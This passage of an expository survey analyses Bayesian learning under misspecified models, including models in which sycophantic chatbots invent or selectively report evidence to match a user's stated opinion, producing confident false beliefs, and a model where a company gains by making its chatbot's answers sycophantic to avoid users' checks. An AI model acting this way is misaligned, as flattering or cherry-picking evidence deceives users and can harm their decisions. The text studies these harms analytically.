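Suppose the claim in the earlier example is true, so 60% of signals are positive. An AI advisor passes on every signal but relabels a fraction f of the positive ones as negative, as a summariser might if it filed mixed results under "no effect". The reader assumes the reports are the raw signals.

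Positive reports now arrive at a rate of 0.6 × (1 − f). As before, positive and negative reports are equally common when f is 1/6. When f is higher, the rate of positive reports is closer to the rate the reader expects if the claim is false, so the reader converges on the falsehood.

At f = 0.3, 42% of reports are positive. This rate diverges from the rate the reader expects for a true claim by 0.0657 per report, but from the rate expected for a false claim by only 0.0008. The log odds against the truth therefore grow by about 0.065 per report. A reader who starts at even odds becomes 99% sure that the claim is false when these log odds reach ln 99, or 4.6, which takes about 71 reports on average. With unaltered signals, the reader would need about 57 to become 99% sure of the truth, which is not many fewer.

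If the claim were false, this reader would again conclude that it was false. So when f is above 1/6, the reader's final belief does not depend on whether the claim is true, even though the reports still do.

A reader who knows f can correct for it. At f = 0.3, this reader expects 42% positive reports from a true claim and 28% from a false one. A positive report still multiplies the odds by 1.5, since the advisor never creates positives, but a negative one divides them by only 1.24. The reader becomes 99% sure of the truth after about 102 reports. The reader's estimate of f doesn't have to be exact. A reader who believes that f is 0.25 will still reach the truth as long as the real figure is below about 0.38.

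As f rises, the informed reader needs more reports, about 1,000 at f = 0.9 and more than 10,000 at f = 0.99. At f = 1 every report is negative whether or not the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the informed reader never moves from even odds. The uninformed reader, however, becomes 99% sure that the claim is false after only 12 of these reports.

Distorting evidence and destroying it therefore call for different remedies. At f = 0.3 the reports still contain the information, so publishing the relabelling rule would be enough for the reader to learn the truth. At f = 1 the information is gone, and publishing the rule would only restore the reader's doubt, so the reader would need another source to learn the truth. Most real distortion presumably falls in between, where disclosure helps but readers need more evidence than they would have needed without the advisor.

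### Learners whose actions decide what they see

In these examples the reader's actions don't affect the evidence, but people often act on what they believe, and their actions determine what they see next. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor who praises or criticises each student after a first attempt at a task and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, and the instructor's comments have no effect. Students who did badly the first time still tend to do better the second time, and students who did well tend to do worse, because an unusual result is usually followed by a more ordinary one. An instructor who ignores this regression to the mean concludes that criticism improves performance and praise worsens it.

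The instructor then criticises more students, including some who did fairly well. If the penalty for misjudging a student's work is small enough, the instructor ends up criticising almost everyone. More teaching experience doesn't help, because every class shows the same pattern.

Esponda and Pouzo call a resting point of this kind a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. It consists of a strategy σ, which gives the frequency of each action, and a belief, and it has two conditions:

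1. Every action in use is the best one, given the belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to hypotheses θ that minimise the weighted divergence K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × D(Q(·|x) ‖ Q_θ(·|x)).

The sum runs over actions x. Q(·|x) is the true distribution of what follows x, and Q_θ(·|x) is the distribution that θ predicts. Actions the learner never takes have zero weight, so the evidence does not constrain beliefs about them. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the learner's behaviour converges, it must converge to an equilibrium of this kind.

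It may not settle down. In another of their examples, a seller can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price only 20. The seller assumes that sales equal a − b × price, but considers only values of a between 33 and 40 and of b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, which are both outside those ranges.

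If the seller always charged the low price of 2, the best-fitting line would have a = 40 and b = 3. That line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100, so the seller would raise the price. Actual sales of only 2 would then push the estimate back until the low price looked better again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges the low price 35 times out of 36. The seller loses only about 2% of revenue, but never stops trying the high price.

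Nyarko's *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (1991) studies a special case of this problem and finds that the seller's price never converges. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto's *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that in some such examples the share of time spent on each action converges even though the action itself does not. In others, even the shares keep changing.

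*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) gives, for a simple case, the exact conditions under which beliefs cycle. A learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, sees the payoff only of the action chosen, and has two models of the payoffs, both of which may be wrong. The learner uses Thompson sampling, a common method in online pricing and recommendation. For each choice, it picks one of the models at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and acts as if that model were true.

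If both models recommend the same action, the learner takes it every time and Berk's theorem applies. If they recommend different actions, there are three possibilities:

- **Uniform dominance.** One model fits better whichever action the learner takes, and the learner becomes certain of it.
- **Self-confirming.** Each model fits better when the learner follows its recommendation. The learner becomes certain of one of them, and early luck decides which.
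- **Self-defeating.** Each model fits worse when the learner follows its recommendation. Belief then moves back and forth between the two forever.

Their main application is again a seller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that true average sales are 15 − 2 × price. The seller thinks that raising the price by 1 reduces sales by only 1, and is unsure whether sales are 12 − price, which would make 6 the best price, or 8 − price, which would make it 4. At a price of 6, the two models predict sales of 6 and 2, and actual sales average 3, which favours the second model. At a price of 4, they predict 8 and 4, and actual sales average 7, which favours the first. Charging either price therefore produces evidence for the model under which the other price is best, and in the long run the seller charges each half the time.

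Suppose instead that the seller overestimates the effect of price. True sales are 15 − price, and the two models are 24 − 2 × price and 16 − 2 × price, which again recommend prices of 6 and 4. At a price of 6, sales average 9, and the models predict 12 and 4. At a price of 4, sales average 11, and the models predict 16 and 8. Each price now produces evidence for the model that recommends it. A seller who starts with even odds on the two models has an even chance of settling permanently on 4, which brings in 44 per period, when 6 would bring in 54.

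Dai and colleagues show that the self-defeating case lies outside the Berk–Nash framework because the learner's beliefs never settle, although their long-run distribution (the share of time the learner spends at each level of confidence) does. They expect cycling among *all* the models to be rarer when there are many, because the conditions for it become harder to meet. The result also depends on the learner considering only a short list of models. If a seller with the same mistaken slope considers a continuous range of intercepts and always charges the price that looks best, the seller's beliefs converge.

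For a society, cycling is less worrying than the self-confirming case, because a learner who keeps switching between the options keeps producing evidence about both, which someone with a better model could use. In the self-confirming case, the learner has settled on the worse option and no longer produces evidence about the better one.

### Learning from other people

People learn much of what they know by watching others or hearing their recommendations. Theorems about this kind of learning seem to conflict on how much harm a small error in the learner's model can do.

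In the model of Frick and colleagues, each member of a large population wants to know some quantity, such as the quality of a product. Everyone receives one private signal at the start. After that, each person meets someone at random in every period and sees which of two actions that person takes. Actions depend on tastes as well as beliefs, so people need some idea of how tastes vary. If that idea is correct, almost everyone learns the truth. If it is slightly wrong, the result can be drastic:

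*For any true distribution of tastes, any value of the quantity and any margin of error, however small, there is a mistaken distribution within that margin with the following property. If everyone believes it, almost everyone becomes certain of that one value, whatever the truth is.*

Fake recommendations provide a simple case. Suppose a product's quality runs from 0 to 1, and the share of genuine users who recommend it equals the quality they believe it has. Fakes who always recommend it make up 2% of the population, but everyone thinks the figure is 1%. Everyone sees the overall share of recommendations in each round, as in a simplified version of the model that Frick and colleagues use to explain their result.

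If people believe that quality is 0.30, then 31.4% of the population recommend the product. This is slightly more than they expected, so they revise their estimate to 0.307, which would explain it exactly. A few more of them then recommend the product in the next round, which again slightly exceeds expectations. The estimate passes 0.95 after about 260 rounds and continues towards 1, as it would from any starting point.

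Frick and colleagues describe this learning as "decoupled" from the truth. Other people's behaviour depends on the truth only through their beliefs, and everyone's first private signal has less and less influence. Beliefs stop moving only when the behaviour people see matches what they expect. If people view others correctly, every value meets this condition and the early signals determine which one the population settles on, but if their view is slightly mistaken, perhaps only one value meets it.

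Some mistakes have less extreme effects. More generally, Frick and colleagues find that the possible truths divide into a finite number of intervals, and the population comes to hold the same belief wherever in an interval the truth lies. People who underestimate how much tastes vary end up with a middling belief whatever the truth is, while people who overestimate it tend towards one extreme or the other.

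In *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, Bohren and Hauser (2021) model people who act one after another, each seeing a private signal and everything that earlier people did. The question they face has only two possible answers. People may misread their own signals, misjudge how others read theirs, or both. Bohren and Hauser prove that if these errors are small enough, everyone who learns from others reaches the truth with probability 1.

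Larger errors can stop people from learning the truth. In one of Bohren and Hauser's examples, people with a partisan bias read a signal that should lead an undecided person to give one side's answer probability s as if it supported that answer with probability s^ν, where ν is below 1. At ν = 0.4, evidence that should bring someone to 30% brings them to 62%. Mild bias does no lasting harm, moderate bias makes beliefs cycle, and severe bias makes people certain of the favoured answer even when it is false. The same happens to people who read their own signals correctly but do not realise that others are biased. The outcome also depends on how many people are unbiased. In the case they plot, if half the population is unbiased, everyone learns the truth as long as ν is above 0.4. If 80% are unbiased, everyone learns it however biased the rest are.

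The difference arises mainly because independent evidence keeps arriving in Bohren and Hauser's model, whereas no new evidence arrives after the first period in the model of Frick and colleagues. Bohren and Hauser assume that some people always act only on their own signals, and that others know such people exist. The actions of these independent people continue to reflect the truth, however confident the rest become. *Social Learning with Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2018), an earlier version, also allows for a stream of public signals, which can provide independent evidence too.

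Frick and colleagues find that when the number of possible answers is finite, small enough errors are harmless even in their own model, because no rival answer is close enough to explain a slight surprise better than the truth does. The more answers there are, the smaller the error has to be to be harmless. They conclude that a central bank or consumer agency might sometimes do better to release vague rather than precise information.

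That protection disappears under what Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, call slow learning. If everyone sees all earlier actions and nobody acts independently, people rely more on the crowd as they become confident, so their actions reveal less of their private information. The evidence for the truth then becomes so weak that a tiny misreading can outweigh it, even when only a few answers are possible.

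| Setting | Possible answers | Evidence that stays tied to the truth | Effect of a small enough error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues (2020) | A continuous range | None after the first period | Can make everyone certain of one fixed answer |
| Frick and colleagues (2020) | A finite number | None after the first period | None in the long run |
| Frick and colleagues (2021), everyone sees all earlier actions | A finite number | Fades as people grow confident | Can make everyone certain of one fixed answer |
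| Bohren and Hauser (2021) | Two | Some people always act on their own signals | None in the long run |

The two sets of results are compatible and differ less than the table suggests. Frick and colleagues show that a small error can still bring everyone close to the same wrong answer if independent evidence continues but is weak enough. Bohren and Hauser's guarantee covers errors below some threshold, which may be very low if few people think for themselves. In practice, then, it matters how much independent evidence a population still receives compared with the size of its shared mistake.

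Experts can supply some of that evidence, but they need to know exactly how many other people are mistaken. Frick and colleagues add a group who know both this number and the true distribution of tastes. This group learns the truth, and if the others' mistake is small, the group's behaviour keeps them approximately right. But if the experts are even slightly wrong about the number of mistaken people, they too can become certain of the same fixed answer as everyone else.

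These results all concern the long run. After any fixed number of periods, a small enough error has only a small effect, and in the fake-recommendation example the damage takes hundreds of rounds. Frick and colleagues point out that stopping the exchange of opinions early can therefore leave a mistaken population better off.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses with one another but doesn't test whether any of them is good enough. A learner can test this separately with a *predictive check*, which compares the favoured hypothesis's predictions with what has actually happened. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains why this can work. If even the best hypothesis has a divergence above zero, it must mispredict what the learner sees after at least one of the actions in use, and with enough data the learner could detect the error.

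A reader may need many reports before suspecting that their model is wrong. The table below applies a simple check to the relabelling advisor when the claim is true, comparing the actual share of positives with the share predicted by the reader's eventual belief. The last column gives the number of reports at which the gap reaches about two standard errors, a common threshold for suspicion.

| Share of positives relabelled | Positive reports | Reader's eventual belief | Reports to 99% confidence | Reports before the misfit shows |
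|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | True | 142 | 256 |
| 20% | 48% | False | 283 | 144 |
| 30% | 42% | False | 71 | 2,300 |
| One third | 40% | False | 57 | Never |
| 50% | 30% | False | 28 | 92 |

At 20%, an alert reader would notice that something was wrong before becoming sure of the falsehood. At 30%, the reader is sure after 71 reports but would need about 2,300 to notice anything odd. At one third, the reports from a true claim look exactly like the raw signals from a false one, so no amount of checking can tell them apart. The most dangerous distortions are therefore those that make the truth resemble a hypothesis the reader already has, rather than the largest ones. Readers with the 79% frame fall in between, becoming 99% sure of the falsehood after about 56 signals, though they would need about 200 to notice the misfit.

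Checking has other drawbacks. A reader who repeats the check after every report needs a stricter threshold, because a sound model will eventually fail a two-standard-error test by chance. A failed check also shows that something is wrong but not what. The reader at 50% who sees too few positives might suspect the advisor or decide that the claim is even more false than it first seemed.

Learning from others can hide the misfit completely. In the model of Frick and colleagues, beliefs usually settle where observed behaviour matches expectations, so almost everyone's predictions are correct in the long run. People who are confident in a false answer then have an excellent record of predictions to support it. Even when evidence contradicts their model, people may keep it. Bohren and Hauser point to work in which limited attention leads people to ignore information that would overturn their model,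 and to work in which people change models only when a rival fits significantly better.

Adding hypotheses can also help. Esponda and Pouzo note that one extra parameter, for how much a student's second performance depends on the first, would be enough for the instructor to learn that neither praise nor criticism has any effect.

It works less well for the reader with the relabelling advisor. Suppose the reader realises that the advisor may be relabelling positives, but doesn't know how often, and treats every value of f from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the true f is 0.3, the reader eventually learns the truth, because 42% of reports are positive and a false claim would produce at most 40%. But the reader needs roughly 3,700 reports to become 99% sure, compared with 102 for a reader who knows f.

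If the true f is 0.5, the reader never learns the truth, because a share of 30% could come from either a true claim with half its positives relabelled or a false claim with a quarter relabelled. The reader ends up stuck at 40% confidence in the claim, much like the readers who didn't know how reliable their source was. This is far better than false certainty, but what protects the reader from a wrong answer also prevents them from reaching the right one.

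Frick and colleagues find something similar for populations. If people give some probability to the true distribution of tastes, there is no single answer that they all become certain of regardless of the truth. But they may be unable to tell whether the behavior they watch reflects the quantity they care about or other people's tastes. And if they start out nearly sure of the wrong distribution, their beliefs will follow the mistaken path for a long time before leaving it.

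Learners who choose their own evidence may fail to converge on the truth even when it is among their hypotheses. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) and *Part II* (2026) study this case. The true belief is always a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but there are typically many others. In one example, the learner has to estimate both the height and the slope of a straight line. A curve of wrong beliefs can sustain themselves because each leads the learner to choose an action whose average outcome the belief predicts exactly. The learner would have to try a different action to discover the mistake, and has no immediate reason to do so.

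The reader with the relabelling advisor could look at some raw signals, which would take less work than collecting thousands of reports or lengthening the list of hypotheses. At f = 0.3, the advisor has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of leaving ten positive signals all unaltered. Comparing ten original positives with the advisor's reports of them would therefore reveal the relabelling 97% of the time, provided the advisor treats the checked signals like the rest. The comparison would work equally well at f = 1/3, where no check on the reports alone could succeed. It requires that the original signals still exist and that the reader can access them.

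## Models of one person talking to an agreeable chatbot

The relabelling advisor distorts evidence in one direction whatever the reader believes, but a sycophantic chatbot distorts it towards the opinion the user has just voiced, so its bias changes whenever the user's opinion does. Chandra and colleagues built their model to test whether this feedback could make even a careful reasoner confident of something false.

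### A hundred rounds with a sycophant

In each round of the model, the user voices an opinion on a claim, the bot privately draws two data points and chooses what to report, and the user updates on the report. The claim is true in the simulations. The user picks the opinion at random in proportion to their current belief, so someone who is 70% sure of the claim has a 70% chance of affirming it. The data points follow the same 0.6 and 0.4 probabilities as the signals in the earlier example.

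The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the bot is sycophantic in a given round. Otherwise the bot is impartial and picks one of the two data points at random to report truthfully. When an *inventing* bot is sycophantic, it reports whatever would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion they just voiced, whether or not the report is true. A *factual* bot has to report one of the two real data points, so it can raise the user's confidence only if at least one of them supports that opinion. Neither bot is set up to promote a particular conclusion, and neither is told whether the claim is true.

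There are also two kinds of user. A naive user assumes that the bot is always impartial. An informed user knows how the bot produces both kinds of response but not how often it gives each. This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then revises their beliefs about π and the claim together.

All users start at even odds on the claim. For each of eleven values of π from 0 to 1, Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted those in which the user at any point became at least 99% sure that the claim was false. They call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. With an impartial bot, it happens only rarely and by chance.

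| Bot | User | Rate of confident error |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing | Naive | Rises with π, reaching 50% at π = 1 |
| Factual | Naive | Lower, but still rises with π, and is above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1 |
| Inventing | Informed | Much lower; above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declines |
| Factual | Informed | Lower than for a naive user; above the baseline from π = 0.2 |

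At π = 1 the inventing bot gives the user no information about the world, so a naive user is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth. Chandra and colleagues attribute the outcome to the first opinion the user voices. This slightly overstates that opinion's influence, because the user may voice the opposite one in the next round. By our calculation, the user's final belief matches the first opinion about 74% of the time.

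To separate sycophancy from plain inaccuracy, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invents reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This bot also made some naive users confident in a false belief, but at every value of π above zero it misled significantly fewer of them than the sycophantic bot did. The feedback between the user's opinion and the bot's reports therefore adds to the harm done by false reports.

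### The point at which errors become permanent

The simulations show how often users go wrong within 100 rounds, but not whether they would recover if they kept talking. The following derivation uses only the paper's assumptions, but it is not in the paper.

A naive user who is already almost certain of the falsehood voices it in nearly every round. As before, each report moves the user's log odds by 0.405, towards the truth if the report is positive and away from it if the report is negative.

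With the inventing bot, positive reports come only from impartial rounds, so their share is 0.6 × (1 − π). The expected step towards the truth is

0.405 × [2 × 0.6 × (1 − π) − 1] = 0.405 × (0.2 − 1.2π)

This is negative when π exceeds 1/6. For this user, the bot is equivalent to the relabelling advisor, with π as the share of positives it relabels, so the threshold is the same.

With the factual bot, a sycophantic round still produces a positive report if both data points are positive, which happens 36% of the time. The share of positive reports is 0.6 × (1 − π) + 0.36π, and the expected step is

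0.405 × (0.2 − 0.48π)

which is negative when π exceeds 5/12.

Below these thresholds, a naive user who has become confident of the falsehood eventually drifts back toward the truth. Above them, the user's belief moves further into error on average, and some users never return. A chatbot that states only true facts can therefore produce a stable error by choosing which ones to present, though this takes two and a half times as much sycophancy as inventing facts.

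By the same calculation, a user talking to the inventing bot moves away from the truth on average once their confidence in the truth falls below 0.6 − 0.1/π. At π = 0.6 this threshold is 43%, so a single negative report, which takes a user from 50% to 40%, is enough to cross it. With the factual bot at the same π, the threshold is 15%, and a user starting at 50% crosses it only after five more negative reports than positive ones.

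The standard random-walk formula then gives the chance that a naive user who starts at even odds will *ever* become 99% sure of the falsehood. These chances should be slightly higher than those for 100 rounds.

| π | Inventing bot | Factual bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 8% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

It is hard to say whether real chatbots lie above the thresholds. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50% to 70% from tests by Fanous and colleagues, which would put the models above both thresholds. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that in the same tests, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. If π counted only those switches, it would be just under 1/6. Neither figure measures exactly how often a reply in a long conversation tracks the user's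 opinion rather than the evidence, which is what π stands for.

The user's starting point matters even more. Suppose a naive user starts out 88% sure of the truth, which is equivalent to a lead of five positive reports. With the inventing bot at π = 0.6, their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood falls from 36% to about 0.3%. At π = 1 it is about 0.06%, lower than the 0.1% with an impartial bot, because the sycophant mostly agrees with their correct opinion.

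The model explains well how an undecided person could be persuaded either way, but it explains poorly how someone comes to believe an idea they first thought absurd. The cases that prompted the paper are of the second kind, including that of an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. In such cases, something else would have to make the idea plausible first.

One possibility is that people don't always voice opinions in proportion to how much they believe them. A worried person may keep asking about something frightening that they think is unlikely. If a naive user voices the falsehood in every round regardless of what they believe, the inventing bot at π = 0.6 moves their log odds towards it by about 0.21 per round, wherever they started. Someone who began at one in a thousand would be 99% sure after about 55 rounds.

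### How ideal the Bayesians are

Chandra and colleagues' title says that sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spiralling "even in ideal Bayesians". The naive user is ideal only in applying Bayes' rule without error. This user assigns zero probability to the bot being sycophantic and never revises their model of it, so they have a dogmatic prior about their source and a misspecified model of their evidence. Berk's theorem leads us to expect errors of this kind.

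A suspicious person could also sometimes catch these errors. At π = 1 the inventing bot agrees with everything the user says, even when the user changes sides. An impartial bot would agree with an undecided user about half the time, so it would have about a one in a thousand chance of agreeing ten times in a row. A real person might notice such a run, but the naive user doesn't consider the possibility that the bot is biased towards agreement, and so can't infer it from the run.

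The informed user is a better test of the phrase because this user's model is right. Ville's bound, which limits how often correct likelihoods can mislead a reader, therefore applies, with the likelihood of a report averaged over the values of π that the user considers possible. If the user starts at even odds, the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood, averaged over their prior on π, is at most 1 in 99. This holds for both the inventing and the factual bot, and for conversations of any length.

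Readers of an impartial source have a 1 in 130 chance of making the same error through bad luck alone, so on average sycophancy can raise the informed user's risk by at most about a third. At π = 0.6, a naive user talking to an inventing bot faces 36 times the maximum risk for an informed user.

The published results fit this. Chandra and colleagues describe the effects that remain after their interventions as small increases, in some cases, over the baseline of an impartial bot. These increases are statistically significant, but with 10,000 runs per setting, so is a rise from 0.5% to 0.8%. They reply that small rates matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". That is a fair point about public health, but a different claim from saying ideal reasoning offers little protection.

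The cap still leaves some room for harm because it applies to the average over the user's prior, so the rate at one value of π can be higher if the rate at others is lower. If every real chatbot had a π between 0.5 and 0.7, a user who started by thinking all values equally likely could be confidently wrong up to about 5% of the time. If the user were told the correct π, the 1 in 99 cap would hold at that value, which is a reason to publish measured values of π rather than a general warning that chatbots flatter people.

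Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor raises a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. Such persuasion has a limit. If the judge understands the strategy and convicts only when at least 99% certain, at most one in a hundred of the people convicted will be innocent, however the prosecutor arranges the evidence.

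### Why selected truths are harder to discount

An informed user ends up confidently wrong more often with the factual bot than with the inventing bot, the reverse of the result for a naive user. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect when a bot selects facts than when it invents them.

In their set-up, an impartial bot agrees 40% of the time when a user voices the falsehood. An inventing bot with π = 1 always agrees, so the user can soon detect its sycophancy, but a factual one agrees only 64% of the time. That is close to the 60% rate at which an impartial bot would agree if the user's opinion were true, so the factual sycophant looks much like an honest source confirming a correct opinion.

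The informed user also has good reason to keep listening to the factual bot. Suppose the user knows that π is 0.6. With the inventing bot, a report that agrees with the user multiplies the odds of the user's opinion by only about 1.1, while one that disagrees divides them by the full 1.5, because the bot never invents a disagreement. One disagreement should therefore count for about as much as four agreements. With the factual bot, an agreement multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and a disagreement divides them by about 1.8. The factual bot's disagreement is stronger evidence because it may mean that neither data point supported the user's opinion.

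A user who knows π can thus learn the truth from a factual bot even at π = 1, where they would learn nothing from an inventing bot. Requiring chatbots to report only facts preserves information, as publishing the rule did for the relabelling advisor. But under this requirement, an informed user who is unsure of π keeps updating on the bot's reports, even though they would have stopped trusting an obvious flatterer.

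### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion with a different model, which doesn't limit the number of hypotheses. The user has seen initial data d₀ and holds a posterior p(h | d₀) over hypotheses h. The user picks a hypothesis h* at random from this posterior and tells the chatbot. The chatbot then generates new data d₁ from p(d | h*), as if the user's hypothesis were true. The user treats d₁ as evidence from the world and updates on it.

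To find the user's average belief afterwards, we weight each possible posterior by how often it arises. The chance of a particular d₁ is the sum over h* of p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀). By Bayes' rule, the new posterior is

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) × p(h′ | d₀)

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h′. The sum in the denominator is exactly the chance of d₁. When we multiply the two and add up over all possible d₁, they cancel, which leaves

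average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = Σ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. Across many such users, average confidence in each hypothesis stays where it was, and the same argument applies to every later round.

Each individual, however, grows more certain. If the user keeps to h*, the data all come from that hypothesis, and the user's belief concentrates on it as it would on the truth with an honest source. It makes no difference if the user instead picks a new hypothesis from their current beliefs in every round. In both cases the chatbot produces each new item with exactly the probability that the user's beliefs assign to it, so any given sequence of data has the same probability.

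In the example with two hypotheses and signals of 0.6 and 0.4, if a thousand users start 60% sure of a true claim, about 600 will become certain that it is true and 400 certain that it is false. Their average confidence in the claim is still 60%, so as a group they have learned nothing. Users who start at even odds approach certainty as fast as they would with genuine evidence, taking about 59 reports on average to reach 99% one way or the other.

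Batista and Griffiths' bot is milder than Chandra and colleagues' inventing bot, agreeing with the user only 60% of the time in the example. Among users who start 60% sure of the truth, about 74% would become certain of it after talking to the inventing bot at π = 1, compared with 60% for Batista and Griffiths' bot. Among those who start 40% sure, the inventing bot would leave only 26% certain of the truth. The inventing bot amplifies users' initial leanings, whereas with Batista and Griffiths' bot the proportion of users who become certain of the truth matches their initial degree of belief in it.

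Their bot is also harder to detect than the relabelling advisor. Comparing predictions with reports can expose that advisor at most settings, but it fails against their bot even with unlimited data, because the bot produces data with the probabilities that users expect. The user would need evidence that does not pass through the chatbot. A user who is nearly certain of the falsehood and treats all evidence alike drifts back to the truth only if more than half of it comes directly from the world.

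The derivation assumes that users treat the chatbot's data as independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths tested the predicted rise in confidence on people playing a number game, and note that the results may not apply to political or social beliefs because the game's stakes were low. They also say that a chatbot should often match the user's assumptions in creative work, where there may be no truth to find.

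### Other sources, memory and leaving

In both models the user hears only from the chatbot. Suppose a naive user also receives impartial signals from elsewhere and gives them the same weight. The outcome then depends on the sycophantic share of all their evidence. With an inventing bot at π = 0.6, three outside signals for every chatbot report would reduce that share to 15%, just below the 1/6 threshold. With a factual bot, one outside signal for every two reports would be enough. The outside signals have to be independent of the user's opinion, and signals from friends and search results often are not.

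Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, extend Chandra and colleagues' work by treating the log odds of the false view, H, as a quantity that changes continuously. In the symmetric case, with no outside evidence, their equation amounts to

dH/dt = aH − 2r × sinh H

The first term is the feedback, whose strength, a, is the product of how strongly the assistant echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery. The second term pulls the user back towards even odds. If a is below 2r, the user returns to even odds. If a is above 2r, even odds is unstable, and the user's belief settles at one of two points, one on each side.

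The model treats outside evidence as a steady push against the false view. Without it, when r = 0.5 and a = 2, the false resting point is at about 90% confidence. A push of 0.9 or more removes that resting point, and the user crosses to the true side. Half that push only lowers confidence to about 88%. If the model is right, moderate evidence could seem to have no effect on a person even when somewhat stronger evidence would change their mind.

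However, there are reasons not to rely too heavily on this model. Bayes' rule contains no pull towards even odds, so the model has a resting point only because of an added assumption about psychology. Reaching 99% confidence would also require feedback more than ten times the threshold, which does not fit well with the description of unshakeable conviction. Ghosh and colleagues have not fitted the equation to data from people.

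A user can also check what the chatbot reports. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that chooses how its chatbot turns its own estimate into an answer. The user knows this policy but not whether the chatbot is as reliable on their topic as the company advertises, and the company wants it to appear that reliable. If the chatbot's estimate is 10 points away from what the user expects, an answer 6 points away from that expectation would be sycophantic, and one 14 points away would be an exaggeration.

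If users check every answer equally often, the company does best to exaggerate, because a more reliable chatbot's answers would differ more from what users expect. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best to make at least some answers sycophantic, since users check those less. No pattern of checking makes complete honesty optimal. So the seemingly sensible habit of checking only what sounds wrong can encourage the flattery that Chandra and colleagues take as given. The model assumes that the company cares only about its reputation for reliability. It also assumes, for simplicity, that checks reveal the truth exactly, but noisier checks would still give a company with a less reliable chatbot a reason to avoid scrutiny.

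Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, cite Chandra and colleagues, and Batista and Griffiths, for the worry that sycophantic AI pushes people to extremes. In their model, users who expect a certain amount of sycophancy allow for it and recover the information in the advice, so the amount makes no difference. Sycophancy matters only when it exceeds what users are used to or when users are naive about it. They developed the model to explain an experiment in which measurably sycophantic advice brought opposite-leaning people closer together. This result is good evidence against assuming that most users are fully naive. It is weaker evidence about spirals, because participants had a separate conversation for each decision, whereas the feedback in the other models builds up over many rounds on one question.

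Memory could make long conversations worse than these models predict. Chandra and colleagues' bot draws new data each round and responds only to the user's latest opinion, so a user who starts to voice doubt about the falsehood gets support for that doubt. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of two-way influence to the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The largest accumulated influence was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion. A chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier messages would keep supporting the falsehood after the user began to doubt it. However, the logs come from people who mostly felt harmed by chatbots, and an earlier message can predict a later one without causing it.

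Finally, real users can end the conversation. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who starts at even odds needs at least 12 reports to become 99% sure of anything, so a shorter conversation cannot make them that sure of a falsehood. But stopping can also make a temporary error permanent. With an inventing bot at π = 0.1, about 3% of naive users at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood, and all of them would recover if they kept talking. A user who leaves at that point might cancel a vaccination appointment because of the error.

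## Models of a population that shares an AI

A sycophantic chatbot misleads each user separately, in whichever direction that user already leans. If the AI also learns from its users, one person's mistake can spread to the whole population. Qiu and colleagues modeled this feedback loop mathematically to find out when it leads to lock-in.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In this model, each user measures an unknown quantity μ once per round, with independent noise. A user's *private belief* uses only their own measurements. Its mean is the average of those measurements, and its precision (one divided by the variance) grows by the same amount every round. The user also holds an *aggregate belief*, which combines the private belief with the AI's latest report. The AI receives everyone's aggregate beliefs, combines them and broadcasts the result as its report for the next round.

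A trust matrix, W, sets how much weight each party gives the others. Its entry w_ij is the factor by which party i multiplies the precision that party j claims, so 0 means ignoring j and 1 means taking j at face value. Users do not talk to one another. The AI multiplies each user's claimed precision by λ₁, and each user multiplies the AI's by λ₂. If p stands for the private precisions and q for the aggregate ones, then

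q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

and the means combine in proportion to precision. Like the earlier reader whose advisor repeated their own view, users take the AI's report as independent evidence and so count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns the inflated belief and passes it on, and everybody counts it again.

Let N be the number of users plus one for the AI. Qiu and colleagues show that aggregate beliefs converge to μ if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and have zero probability of doing so if it is above 1. The printed theorem refers to the private mean instead of the aggregate belief. That must be a slip, because the proof is about the aggregate belief, and the private mean is an average of independent measurements that always converges to μ.

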